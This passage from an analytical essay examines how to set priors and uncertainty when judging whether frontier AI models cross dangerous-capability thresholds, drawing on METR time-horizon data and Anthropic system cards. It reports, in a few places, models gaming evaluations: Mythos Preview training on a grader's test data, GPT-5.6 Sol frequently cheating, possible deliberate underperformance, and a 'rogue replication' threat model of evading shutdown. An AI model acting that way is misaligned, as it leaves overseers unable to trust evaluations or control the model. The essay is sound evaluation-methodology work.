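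Mythos Preview passed the marks equivalent to 4 and 8 hours of human work on all the tasks Anthropic reported. Three tasks also had a 40-hour mark, and it passed all but the one on a compiler task, where it scored 77% against a mark of 90%. Anthropic concluded that its results on the suite no longer provided evidence that the model was below the threshold, and did not use the suite for the decision.

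Some of the raw scores could still rise, but the suite had no meaningful marks left to compare them with. On one task, the model made a piece of code 399 times faster, and the highest mark was 300. Nobody knows what speed-up to expect from a model that could replace a research team, so an assessor can't assign a likelihood to that score.

Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It also surveyed 18 staff, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that saturation had left Anthropic relying primarily on a survey of 16 people. This evidence is relevant, but to turn it into a likelihood, an assessor would need to know how staff would answer about a model that was above the threshold.

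Anthropic also uses item response theory to combine results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability index. Most of the benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the estimate of its ability less certain.

### Later system cards

By September, Anthropic had stopped running the old suite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 instead reports results from CoBench, an internal test that gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counted Mythos 5.1's result as evidence against that ability.

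This is an improvement because a score below the test's ceiling can again be evidence against high capability. But the 85% mark is a judgement, and the test has errors. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the older Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations.

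The capability index still showed signs of saturation. Its estimate for Mythos 5.1 was 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. The interval extends 7 points above the estimate but less than 4 below it, as we would expect if most benchmarks were too easy for the model. It may also be too narrow, because Anthropic calculates it by refitting the index 100 times, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread of such refits is only half the true sampling error, and the index may behave similarly.

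Anthropic again placed its next model, Mythos 5.2, below the threshold in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed this, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. If that estimate measures the same thing as the doubling the threshold gives as an example, a verdict of "below" leaves out a substantial probability that the model exceeds the threshold.

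### Errors that u_m leaves out

Harder tests would fix saturation, but they would not fix the problem of a test measuring the wrong thing. The formula treats u_m as the whole error and assumes that scores scatter evenly around the true capability. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption routinely fails for AI systems, because phrasing, sampling settings and surrounding context shift scores systematically.

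A test score can understate a model's true capability. In the Mythos Preview results, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-times speed-up on the code-speed task with the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427 times, more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard one. Cheating can also make a score too high. On another task, Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic caught this and excluded the affected attempts, which would otherwise have raised the score.

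Item response theory doesn't solve the problem either, because it can precisely estimate the wrong ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied statistical models that extract underlying abilities from benchmark results. When these models left out the language model's size, the main ability they extracted appeared to be largely a proxy for size. Kearns got better results by letting size influence several separate abilities and allowing for measurement error in the scores. A threshold for one dangerous skill needs a separate estimate of that skill, because a general index could miss a model that is average overall but exceptional at it.

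In the running example, if the model's true capability is 102 and weak prompting lowers its score by 6 points, it scores 96. Deliberate underperformance could have the same effect. With the prior centred on 90, the calculated exceedance probability is 0.7%, so the model passes even though its true capability is above the threshold. Using four times as many tasks would cut u_m to 2 and the exceedance probability to 0.2%, making the assessor more confident in the wrong answer.

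An assessor who suspects a 6-point error but doesn't know its direction could add it to the uncertainty, raising u_m from 4 to √(4² + 6²) = 7.2. The exceedance probability stays at 0.7% and the model still passes, even though this adjustment seems more cautious. The posterior gets wider, but the estimate also moves back towards 90 because the score has less weight. About three quarters of the weight is now on the prior, which is probably too low as well if it came from earlier models that took the same test with the same weak prompting.

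## Priors from earlier models

Earlier models are the obvious source for a prior. Metrologists similarly measure some of the items a factory has already made and use the results to set a prior for the next one.

### How metrologists do it

An annex to JCGM 106, in OIML's edition, gives the calculation. An inspector measures n items from one production process, for example n voltmeters, each with the same measurement uncertainty ũ. The prior mean for the next item is the average of the n readings, and the prior variance is

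u_0² = ũ² + s²

Here s² is the variance of the readings around their average. It covers real differences between the items, while ũ² covers the error in measuring them. Measurement error also scatters the readings, so the formula counts part of it twice and makes the prior slightly too wide. Inspectors often use a histogram of past readings as the prior, which is simpler. The committee objects that this usually needs a large sample and ignores measurement uncertainty.

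Both methods need a production process that is "assumed to be stable and free of drift". A voltmeter manufacturer tries to make the same voltmeter every time, whereas an AI developer intentionally introduces drift by trying to make each model better than the last.

Suppose five earlier models scored 68, 76, 78, 80 and 88, in that order, each with a standard uncertainty of 4. (Figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The formula gives a prior mean of 78 and a u_0 of √(16 + 41.6) = 7.6. If the sixth model scores 96, its exceedance probability is 1.3% and it passes easily. But the scores rose with each model, so nobody who saw them would expect the sixth model's capability to be about 78.

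### Adding a step to the predecessor

A better prior starts from the latest model and adds the expected improvement. If the predecessor's estimated capability is a, with standard uncertainty u_a, and the step to the next model averages d, with standard deviation u_d, then

y_0 = a + d

u_0² = u_a² + u_d²

The variances add because the predecessor's measurement error is independent of how much the next model improves. In the example, the predecessor scored 88 with an uncertainty of 4. The steps between the five scores were 8, 2, 2 and 8, which average 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The prior mean is therefore 88 + 5 = 93, and u_0 is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

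The new model scores 96 with u_m = 4. The prior's weight is 1/25 = 0.04 and the score's is 1/16 = 0.0625, so

y = (0.04 × 93 + 0.0625 × 96) / 0.1025 = 94.83

u = 1/√0.1025 = 3.12

The threshold of 100 is 1.66 standard uncertainties above the estimate. The exceedance probability is 4.9%, and the model just passes the 5% rule.

This pass is fragile because the average step is estimated from only four steps, which leaves it uncertain by about 1.5 points. Including that uncertainty raises u_0 to 5.2 and the exceedance probability to 5.4%. The next section covers fitting growth over many models, which gives a firmer estimate of the step.

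### Errors that both scores share

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the prior and the score as independent evidence, even though the 88 and the 96 came from the same test. If the tasks happen to suit this developer's models, both scores are too high, so the second can't correct the first.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate for its predecessor, GPT-5, was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR described the uncertainty in different models' measurements as "highly correlated", because much of it comes from the choice of tasks. For example, when METR removed seven faulty tasks, both models' time horizons rose by about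 28%.

Handling this correctly requires splitting each score's error into a part that is identical for both models and a part that is separate for each. Suppose the shared part accounts for 12 of the 16 units of measurement variance and the separate part for the other 4.

Now hold the shared error fixed at some value c. Subtracting it from both scores, the predecessor suggests that the new model is at 93 − c, with variance 4 + 9 = 13. The new score suggests 96 − c, with variance 4. These two estimates are independent, so the usual formula applies:

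y = (93/13 + 96/4) / (1/13 + 1/4) − c = 95.29 − c

variance = 1 / (1/13 + 1/4) = 3.06

The assessor doesn't know c, and the two scores can't reveal it, because the gap between them is the same whatever c is. Its mean is zero and its variance is still 12. Averaging over c therefore leaves the estimate at 95.29 and adds 12 to the variance:

u = √(3.06 + 12) = 3.88

The threshold is now only 1.21 standard uncertainties away. The exceedance probability is 11.3%, and the model fails.

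The estimate rose by about half a point because the prior now adds less independent information and gets less weight. Most of the change in the result comes from the larger u. The first calculation in effect treated one task-sampling error as two separate errors that would partly cancel.

The table shows how the result depends on the shared part.

| Shared variance (out of 16) | Uncertainty of the gap between the two scores | Exceedance probability |
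|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 4.9% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 2.8 | 11.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 15.9% |

In the last row, the predecessor adds nothing, and the answer is the same as with no prior at all.

It's unclear which row of the table best describes real tests. Two months after the Codex-Max evaluation, METR (2026) more cautiously stated that the error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller" than those for a single model, which have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. In the table, the gap between two models is as uncertain as a single score when half the variance is shared, so "a bit smaller" suggests that the shared part is somewhat more than half. The model fails in that case too, and it fails even if only a quarter of one unit is shared.

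Past scores also suggest that the models share much of their error, although four steps are too few to settle it. If the errors were independent, measurement error alone would give the steps between successive scores a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, but in the example it was only 3. If 12 units of error variance are shared, the separate errors would explain 8 of the 9 units of variance in those steps, so the true steps must have been more regular than the measured ones. Correcting for this lowers the exceedance probability from 11.3% to 7.9%, which is still a fail.

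The best remedy is evidence about the predecessor from outside the test. Suppose a separate evaluation with different tasks had also put the predecessor at 88, with an uncertainty of 2. Its score on the shared test would then show roughly how far off that test is, as a reference standard does in a calibration. The exceedance probability would fall to 1.9%, and the model would pass.

Another advantage of a predecessor's record is that the new model can't tamper with it. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had deliberately underperformed, but it was less worried partly because its projections from earlier models also made very high reliability on long tasks unlikely. This argument is weaker if the earlier models could also have deceived their testers.

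### Borrowing from many reference models

A single predecessor's score is a crude summary of what earlier models could do. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier models' results on individual test questions to estimate a new model's score on a whole benchmark after running the model on only part of it.

The method first groups questions on which the earlier "reference" models got identical scores. For each group, the prior mean for the new model is the reference models' average score. The prior also assumes that if the reference models did similarly on two groups, the new model probably will too, so a result in one group changes the estimate for the other. When the groups are small enough to be informative, the method picks the question that should reduce uncertainty most. It stops when the estimate has settled and its interval is narrow enough.

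The most relevant experiment compares new models within the reference models' range with new models that are better than all of them. To test the second case, the researchers treated the ten best models as new, discarded the next 20% to create a gap, and drew the reference models from the rest. The table gives their error measure (lower is better) on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

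| Method | New models within the range | New models above the range |
|---|---|---|
| BayesAME | 13.1 | 26.8 |
| Average of randomly chosen questions | 27.8 | 40.8 |
| ProEval, an earlier Bayesian method | 82.6 | 570.8 |

The random average doesn't use reference models, so its higher error in the second column means that the stronger models were harder to estimate even without a prior. BayesAME's advantage over it shrinks from about half to about a third. ProEval also builds its prior from the reference models, and it does far worse than using no prior. One reason is that ProEval estimates the model's average underlying ability and never fully replaces this estimate with the observed scores. BayesAME does, so a bad prior matters less as the test goes on.

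Threshold decisions usually resemble the second column, because the model that might cross a threshold is often the strongest so far. The results suggest that a prior can help if the data can override it, but that a prior too strong to override is risky.

BayesAME would not fix the shared error in the earlier example, because its uncertainty shrinks to zero once the model has answered every benchmark question. An assessor still has to add the task-sampling error afterwards.

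Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tried estimating several new models jointly, so that each model's results informed the others. This improved the estimates when the models behaved alike and made them slightly worse when they didn't. The researchers recommend joint estimation only when there is already good reason to expect similar behaviour.

### Replacing software with a better version

Some new models, such as compressed versions of an existing one, should be less capable than the original. Research on safety-critical software suggests that giving the compressed model the same prior as the original is not cautious, even though it seems to be.

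Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study what an assessor can conclude when a new system replaces an old one and is probably no worse. They measure the probability that a system fails when called on, such as a reactor's shutdown system failing to respond to a real emergency. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor specifies only a few beliefs they can defend, rather than a complete prior, and the reported result is the worst one across all priors that fit those beliefs.

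In one example, the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000, and the new system handles 10,000 demands without failing. If the assessor uses the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, the new system's expected failure probability falls to about 8 in 100,000. But if the assessor is certain only that the new system is no worse than the old one, the expected failure probability could be as high as 14 in 100,000.

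Counterintuitively, a guaranteed improvement over the old system can make passing the test less reassuring, because the old system might have been terrible. A terrible system would fail during 10,000 demands, so passing the test rules it out. But a system that improves on a terrible one may still be poor, and a poor system is more likely to pass than a terrible one.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier pass/fail example, where the threshold is a 5% success rate and the model fails all 50 attempts. Suppose the Beta(1,19) prior describes the original model and the compressed version is certainly no more capable. Using the same prior for the compressed version gives an exceedance probability of 2.9%, so it passes.

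In the worst case, if the original is below the threshold, compression changes nothing. If the original is above it, which has a prior probability of 37.7%, compression brings the model down to just above 5%. This is the success rate above the threshold at which 50 straight failures are most likely, with a probability of 0.95^50 = 7.7%. Multiplying the two gives 0.029. The cases below the threshold contribute 0.267, so the exceedance probability is

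0.029 / (0.029 + 0.267) = 9.8%

The model fails. It would need 69 straight failures to pass, compared with 40 under the simpler calculation.

This worst case is contrived, since nothing about compression would tend to leave a model just above a threshold. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their results may be too conservative to use directly, and suggest using them to check how optimistic another method is. I expect the true figure for most compressed models to be much closer to 2.9%, but the assessor needs evidence about the effects of compression to justify that figure.

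The assessor may not be certain that the new system is no worse than the earlier one. In the reactor example, if the assessor is 90% confident of this, the worst case after 10,000 demands rises from 14 to 24 in 100,000, and no amount of failure-free testing can bring it below about 9 in 100,000.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* why we can rarely be certain that a new system is at least as good as the old one. Bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. A better development process produces better systems on average, but a particular new system may still be worse if it turned out unusually badly or the old one turned out unusually well. Similarly, fine-tuning an AI model can add a skill that the original lacked.

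### When the predecessor is too different

Safety engineers disagree about how similar two systems must be before the record of one counts as evidence about the other. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because a small change makes the old evidence less relevant but not worthless.

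The European Union has a looser rule for AI. Under the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, a developer can skip independent outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference in architecture, capabilities or tool access that could materially increase the risk, and must leave a safety margin for measurement error.

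This rule benefits from the task-sampling error that two models share when they take the same test, which makes the comparison between them more precise than either score. But if the original assessment of the reference model was wrong, the mistake carries over to the new model. The code partly guards against this by requiring the reference model to have completed a full risk assessment, unless it was already on the market when the code appeared. A developer that loses its reference model has six months to find another or assess the new model in full.

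New tools are the easier kind of difference to handle because the assessor can retest the predecessor with them and start the prior from that result. The old score only describes the predecessor with the tools it had at the time. An assessor who relies on it risks repeating the mistake of the engineers who reused the Ariane 4 launcher's inertial platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new conditions would be no more demanding.

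Retesting doesn't help when the predecessor's score is unreliable. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A prior that starts from such a measurement has a poorly known centre, even if the later steps are regular.

A new training method is harder to account for, because past steps may not indicate how large the next one will be. The simplest response is to assume a wider distribution for the step. In the example with 12 units of shared variance, raising the step's standard deviation from 3 to 10 gives an exceedance probability of 15.1%, close to the 15.9% with no prior. If the developer also expects an average step of 15 instead of 5, the probability is 17.4%. With a prior this wide, the assessor does not need a very precise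 estimate of the step, but the predecessor provides hardly any reassurance.

Outsiders may not know when a developer has changed its training method. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked OpenAI for assurances, including that the measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on these answers without verifying them. It still could not rule out a break in the trend from a later algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute.

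METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5 covered further "incremental development", which METR defined as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no relevant change in architecture or in what the model could access. METR later pointed out that this definition is circular, because the assessor has to know how capable the new model is before deciding whether the old evidence applies to it. METR now plans to define such limits by inputs, such as calendar time and the increase in training compute, which an assessor can know before running any test.

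## Priors from trends over time

Four steps give little basis for predicting the next one. An assessor with scores and release dates for many models can instead fit a trend to all of them and extend it to the new model's release date. The best-known such record is METR's time horizon data, which covers models from 2019 onwards.

### The 50% time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits the logistic curve from item response theory to its successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty:

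P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success), and β controls how quickly that chance falls as t increases.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. The two hours refers to how long people take, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The success rate also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

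The same model would have a different horizon if METR used a different set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) includes this dependence in its formal definition of the horizon. METR's current public data cover 228 tasks, and for 29% of them METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the base-2 logarithm of the horizon is a convenient capability scale. One unit is one doubling, and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line.

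### From a fitted line to a prior

Suppose the assessor fits a straight line to n earlier models by least squares, with release date x on one axis and capability on the other. The prior mean y_0 for a new model is the height of the line at its date, x_0. The prior variance has three parts:

u_0² = s²·[1/n + (x_0 − x̄)²/S] + s² + u_shape²

Here x̄ is the average date of the earlier models, S is the sum of their squared distances from that average, and s² is the variance of the scores around the line. The first part is uncertainty about where the line is. An error in the slope tilts the line, so this part grows quickly as x_0 moves away from x̄. The second part accounts for the new model scoring above or below the line, as earlier models did. The third part is uncertainty about whether the trend is a straight line, which standard regression software doesn't report.

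The five invented scores from the previous section were 68, 76, 78, 80 and 88. If those models were released at equal intervals and the new model came one interval later, the fitted line rises by 4.4 points per model and gives a prior mean of 91.2. The scores scatter around the line with a variance of 4.8. The first part of the formula is therefore 4.8 × (0.2 + 0.9) = 5.3, and the second is 4.8. Without the third part, u_0 is √10.1 = 3.2.

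The trend prior looks more precise than the prior built from the predecessor alone, which had a u_0 of 5, but it leaves out the error that all the scores share. A shared error shifts every point by the same amount, so it doesn't add scatter around the line. As before, suppose 12 of the 16 units of measurement variance are shared and 4 are separate. The separate errors then explain 4 of the 4.8 units of scatter, which leaves 0.8 for real differences between models. With the shared error held fixed, the trend predicts 91.2 with variance 5.3 + 0.8 = 6.1, and the new score is 96 with variance 4. Combining them gives 94.1 with variance 2.4. Adding back the 12 shared units raises the variance to 14.4, so u = 3.8. The exceedance probability is then 6.0%, and the model narrowly fails the 5% rule.

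Suppose the assessor lets the trend bend by adding a squared term to the fit. The five scores show no curvature, so the best-fitting curve is still the straight line and the prior mean stays at 91.2. But five scores are too few to rule out curvature, so the variance of the fitted curve rises from 5.3 to 22.1, even with the scatter held at 4.8. The exceedance probability nearly doubles, to 11.5%.

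### Which models to include

The assessor also has to decide how far back the trend should go. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives the horizon's doubling time for different sets of fitted models.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days* |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
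| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*With the old estimates for the earliest models.

Over six months, a doubling time of 196 days implies growth by a factor of 1.9, while 89 days implies a factor of 4.1, so the two forecasts differ by more than a factor of two.

In March 2025, METR's headline estimate was that AI time horizons were doubling every seven months, which implies growth by a factor of 2.4 over the next nine months. METR estimates that they actually grew about sixfold. The original paper also discussed a faster recent trend, with a doubling every four months, which would have given a factor of 4.8. An assessor who used only the longer record because it had more data would have had a prior centred more than one doubling too low.

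There are decent reasons to expect a break in the trend. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have focused much of their training. But using only the data after a break leaves fewer points to fit, and a slope fitted to a year of unusually fast progress will also mislead.

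### Four curves through the same data

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) examined how well the data determine the shape of the trend. METR estimates each AI model's horizon, then fits a line to the results. Moss estimated the horizons and the trend together in one Bayesian model. He also estimated a separate difficulty for each task, because two tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI.

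Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth of the horizon, and gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The others were a quadratic, which accelerates, a power law, which can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off. All four predicted held-out data almost equally well. Their forecasts for a horizon of one month were far apart:

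| Growth curve | Mean date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never reached | – |

The mean dates under the quadratic and the power law both fall outside the 95% interval for exponential growth, although all three curves fit equally well. An assessor who fits only the exponential would therefore treat those dates as very unlikely. As a rough estimate, giving equal weight to the three curves that reach one month puts the mean date in March 2028 and raises the standard uncertainty to 6.3 months, from 3.6 under the exponential alone. This still leaves out the fourth curve. A prior from a single curve is too narrow, and the problem grows the further ahead it forecasts. The four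 curves would nearly agree for a model due next month.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that the more exotic curves would probably fit the early models badly. Kwa expected exponential growth and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and still found that they fitted about equally well, although the older models introduced a visible kink that no smooth curve fitted well. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did, but that comparison didn't include Moss's quadratic or power law.

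The rest of the exchange concerned the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Moss had argued that METR's figures were too high by roughly a factor of ten because they described tasks of typical difficulty for their length and ignored the unusually hard ones. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, so the hard ones already pull it down, and Moss withdrew the description of METR's method. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built another Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the two reanalyses differed mainly in how they treated tasks with guessed human times. It's a bit alarming that two careful people started from nearly the same data and ended up on opposite sides of the published figure. The same disagreement would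 affect any threshold that requires reliable success.

### The slope is firmer than the level

Moss warned that all the intervals were too narrow because the analysis treated the human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and every one would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another.

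If METR's professionals are slower than the experts used to define a threshold, every model's time horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the slope of the trend hardly changes. An assessor can mostly ignore this shared error when judging whether a new model is on trend, but not when judging whether it exceeds 20 hours, because that depends on the absolute length of the horizon.

Each doubling in task length may not reflect the same gain in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but a trend fitted while models were progressing through that easier range is weaker evidence about growth beyond it.

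### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the closest published case to the method described here. METR assessed whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or through "rogue replication", in which a model acquires the resources it needs to run independently of humans and evades attempts to shut it down.

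METR first compared the model with the trend. Its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month doubling times and was consistent with both. METR also checked whether the figure might be far too low. Counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. A larger compute budget made little difference beyond a certain point, and two alternative scaffolds seemed to make the model perform worse.

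In the second step, METR projected the time horizon forward. It resampled its data many times and, in each resample, re-estimated both the growth rate of OpenAI's models and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then extended the growth from that horizon, moving the starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

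METR then compared the projection with a reference level of 20 hours. It thought most reasonable ways of extending the trend would stay under that level, and that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak to pose either danger. Such a model would fail at least half the time on tasks like writing an efficient solver for ultimate tic-tac-toe, and METR had found that agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tests. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR concluded the risk was low unless the trend broke, but cautioned that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

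METR did not state an exceedance probability, but its method implies an upper bound on one. If the 97.5th percentile of a projection is below 20 hours, the projected probability of exceeding 20 hours is less than 2.5%. The resampling accounts for uncertainty in the growth rate and the measurements, but not in the shape of the curve, because every projection used exponential growth.

### A probability of one in six million

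The same figures can be used in the normal formula. On the doubling scale, the interval from 75 to 350 minutes is log2(350/75) = 2.22 units wide. A normal 95% interval is 3.92 standard uncertainties wide, so u_m is about 0.57 doublings. The reference level of 20 hours is log2(1200/162) = 2.89 doublings above the estimate, or about 5.1 standard uncertainties. Without a prior, the probability that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself had a horizon above 20 hours is about 1 in 6 million. A prior from the trend would make this probability even smaller, since the score was close to what the trend predicted.

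That number is not credible. The 95% interval describes the spread of the middle of the distribution, and the formula assumes that the far tail follows the same bell curve. That assumption fails for longer horizons. When METR later measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured in doublings, the upper bound was twice as far from the estimate as the lower bound, because the tests had few tasks long enough to limit the estimate from above.

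The value of u_m also leaves out errors that are large on this scale. METR's switch to new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, or 0.63 doublings, which is more than u_m itself. The choice of curve also matters. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the logistic curve was no longer stretched to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. If an assessor adds one more error, with a standard uncertainty equal to ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, u becomes √(0.57² + 1.2²) = 1.33 and the exceedance probability rises to 1.5%, almost 90,000 times its value without that error.

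The score may also be meaningless, for instance because the model failed on purpose. If the assessor puts the chance of this at 1%, and thinks a model with a meaningless score would have a 10% chance of exceeding 20 hours, this possibility alone contributes 0.1%, about 6,000 times the figure from the formula. Once a threshold is four or five standard uncertainties away, the probability depends almost entirely on how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

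METR's own question, about the models OpenAI might have by April, is more useful. METR did not publish the centre of its projection, but seven months of growth at the slower trend would give one doubling, to 5 hours 24 minutes. If the 97.5th percentile is 13 hours 25 minutes, the standard uncertainty is 0.67 doublings, and the probability of exceeding 20 hours is about 0.2%. Adding half a doubling of uncertainty for the curve's shape raises that probability to 1.2%. These figures are at least believable, and they support METR's conclusion as long as the trend holds.

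### How the forecast fared

The table shows METR's later measurements of OpenAI's models. METR normally counts cheating, such as extracting hidden answers from the test environment, as failure.

| Model | Measured | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 6.5 hours | – |
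| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours |

The figure for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from the online magazine aigazine and probably predates a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from Smith, writing for an AI news site.

The bound still held in April 2026, when OpenAI's best measured model had a time horizon of about 6 hours. That was less than half the projected maximum of 13 hours 25 minutes and close to one doubling above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Even with cheating counted as success, GPT-5.4 stayed just under the bound. The tasks had changed in the meantime, but this had mostly raised recent models' horizons, so GPT-5.4 would probably have scored lower on the old tasks. METR could only measure the models it had access to, and OpenAI may have had stronger ones internally.

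This is weak support for the method, though. A bound at the 97.5th percentile should hold 97.5% of the time, but even if METR's projections were so overconfident that their bounds held only 80% of the time, this one would probably have held too. The likelihood ratio is 0.975/0.8, or about 1.2, so one success only slightly favors the view that the bounds are well calibrated.

By June the measurements had become less reliable. METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours under its usual scoring, which counts cheating attempts as failures. Treated as normal on the doubling scale, that leaves roughly a 14% probability that the horizon was above 20 hours. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold, and discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of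 these numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, citing OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Because the likelihood was almost flat, this judgment rested largely on the prior.

Other trend forecasts did worse than the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had given a median forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was probably at 15 to 40 minutes, roughly the level forecast for the end of the decade.

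*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a smaller forecasting error. In January, Ajeya Cotra started from the long-run trend, allowed for some acceleration, and forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

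### The trend in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on November 20, introduces a new version of the measure with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI has therefore passed the 20-hour reference level, about a year after METR's assessment and well outside its six-month window. A working week is about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, so that prior looks less bad now than in March.

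At this pace, small errors in the date matter. The 60 days that METR allowed for internal use now equal 0.55 doublings, roughly the entire measurement uncertainty for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An assessor who regresses on release date must choose between the day a developer finished a model and the day the public could use it, and the gap between them varies.

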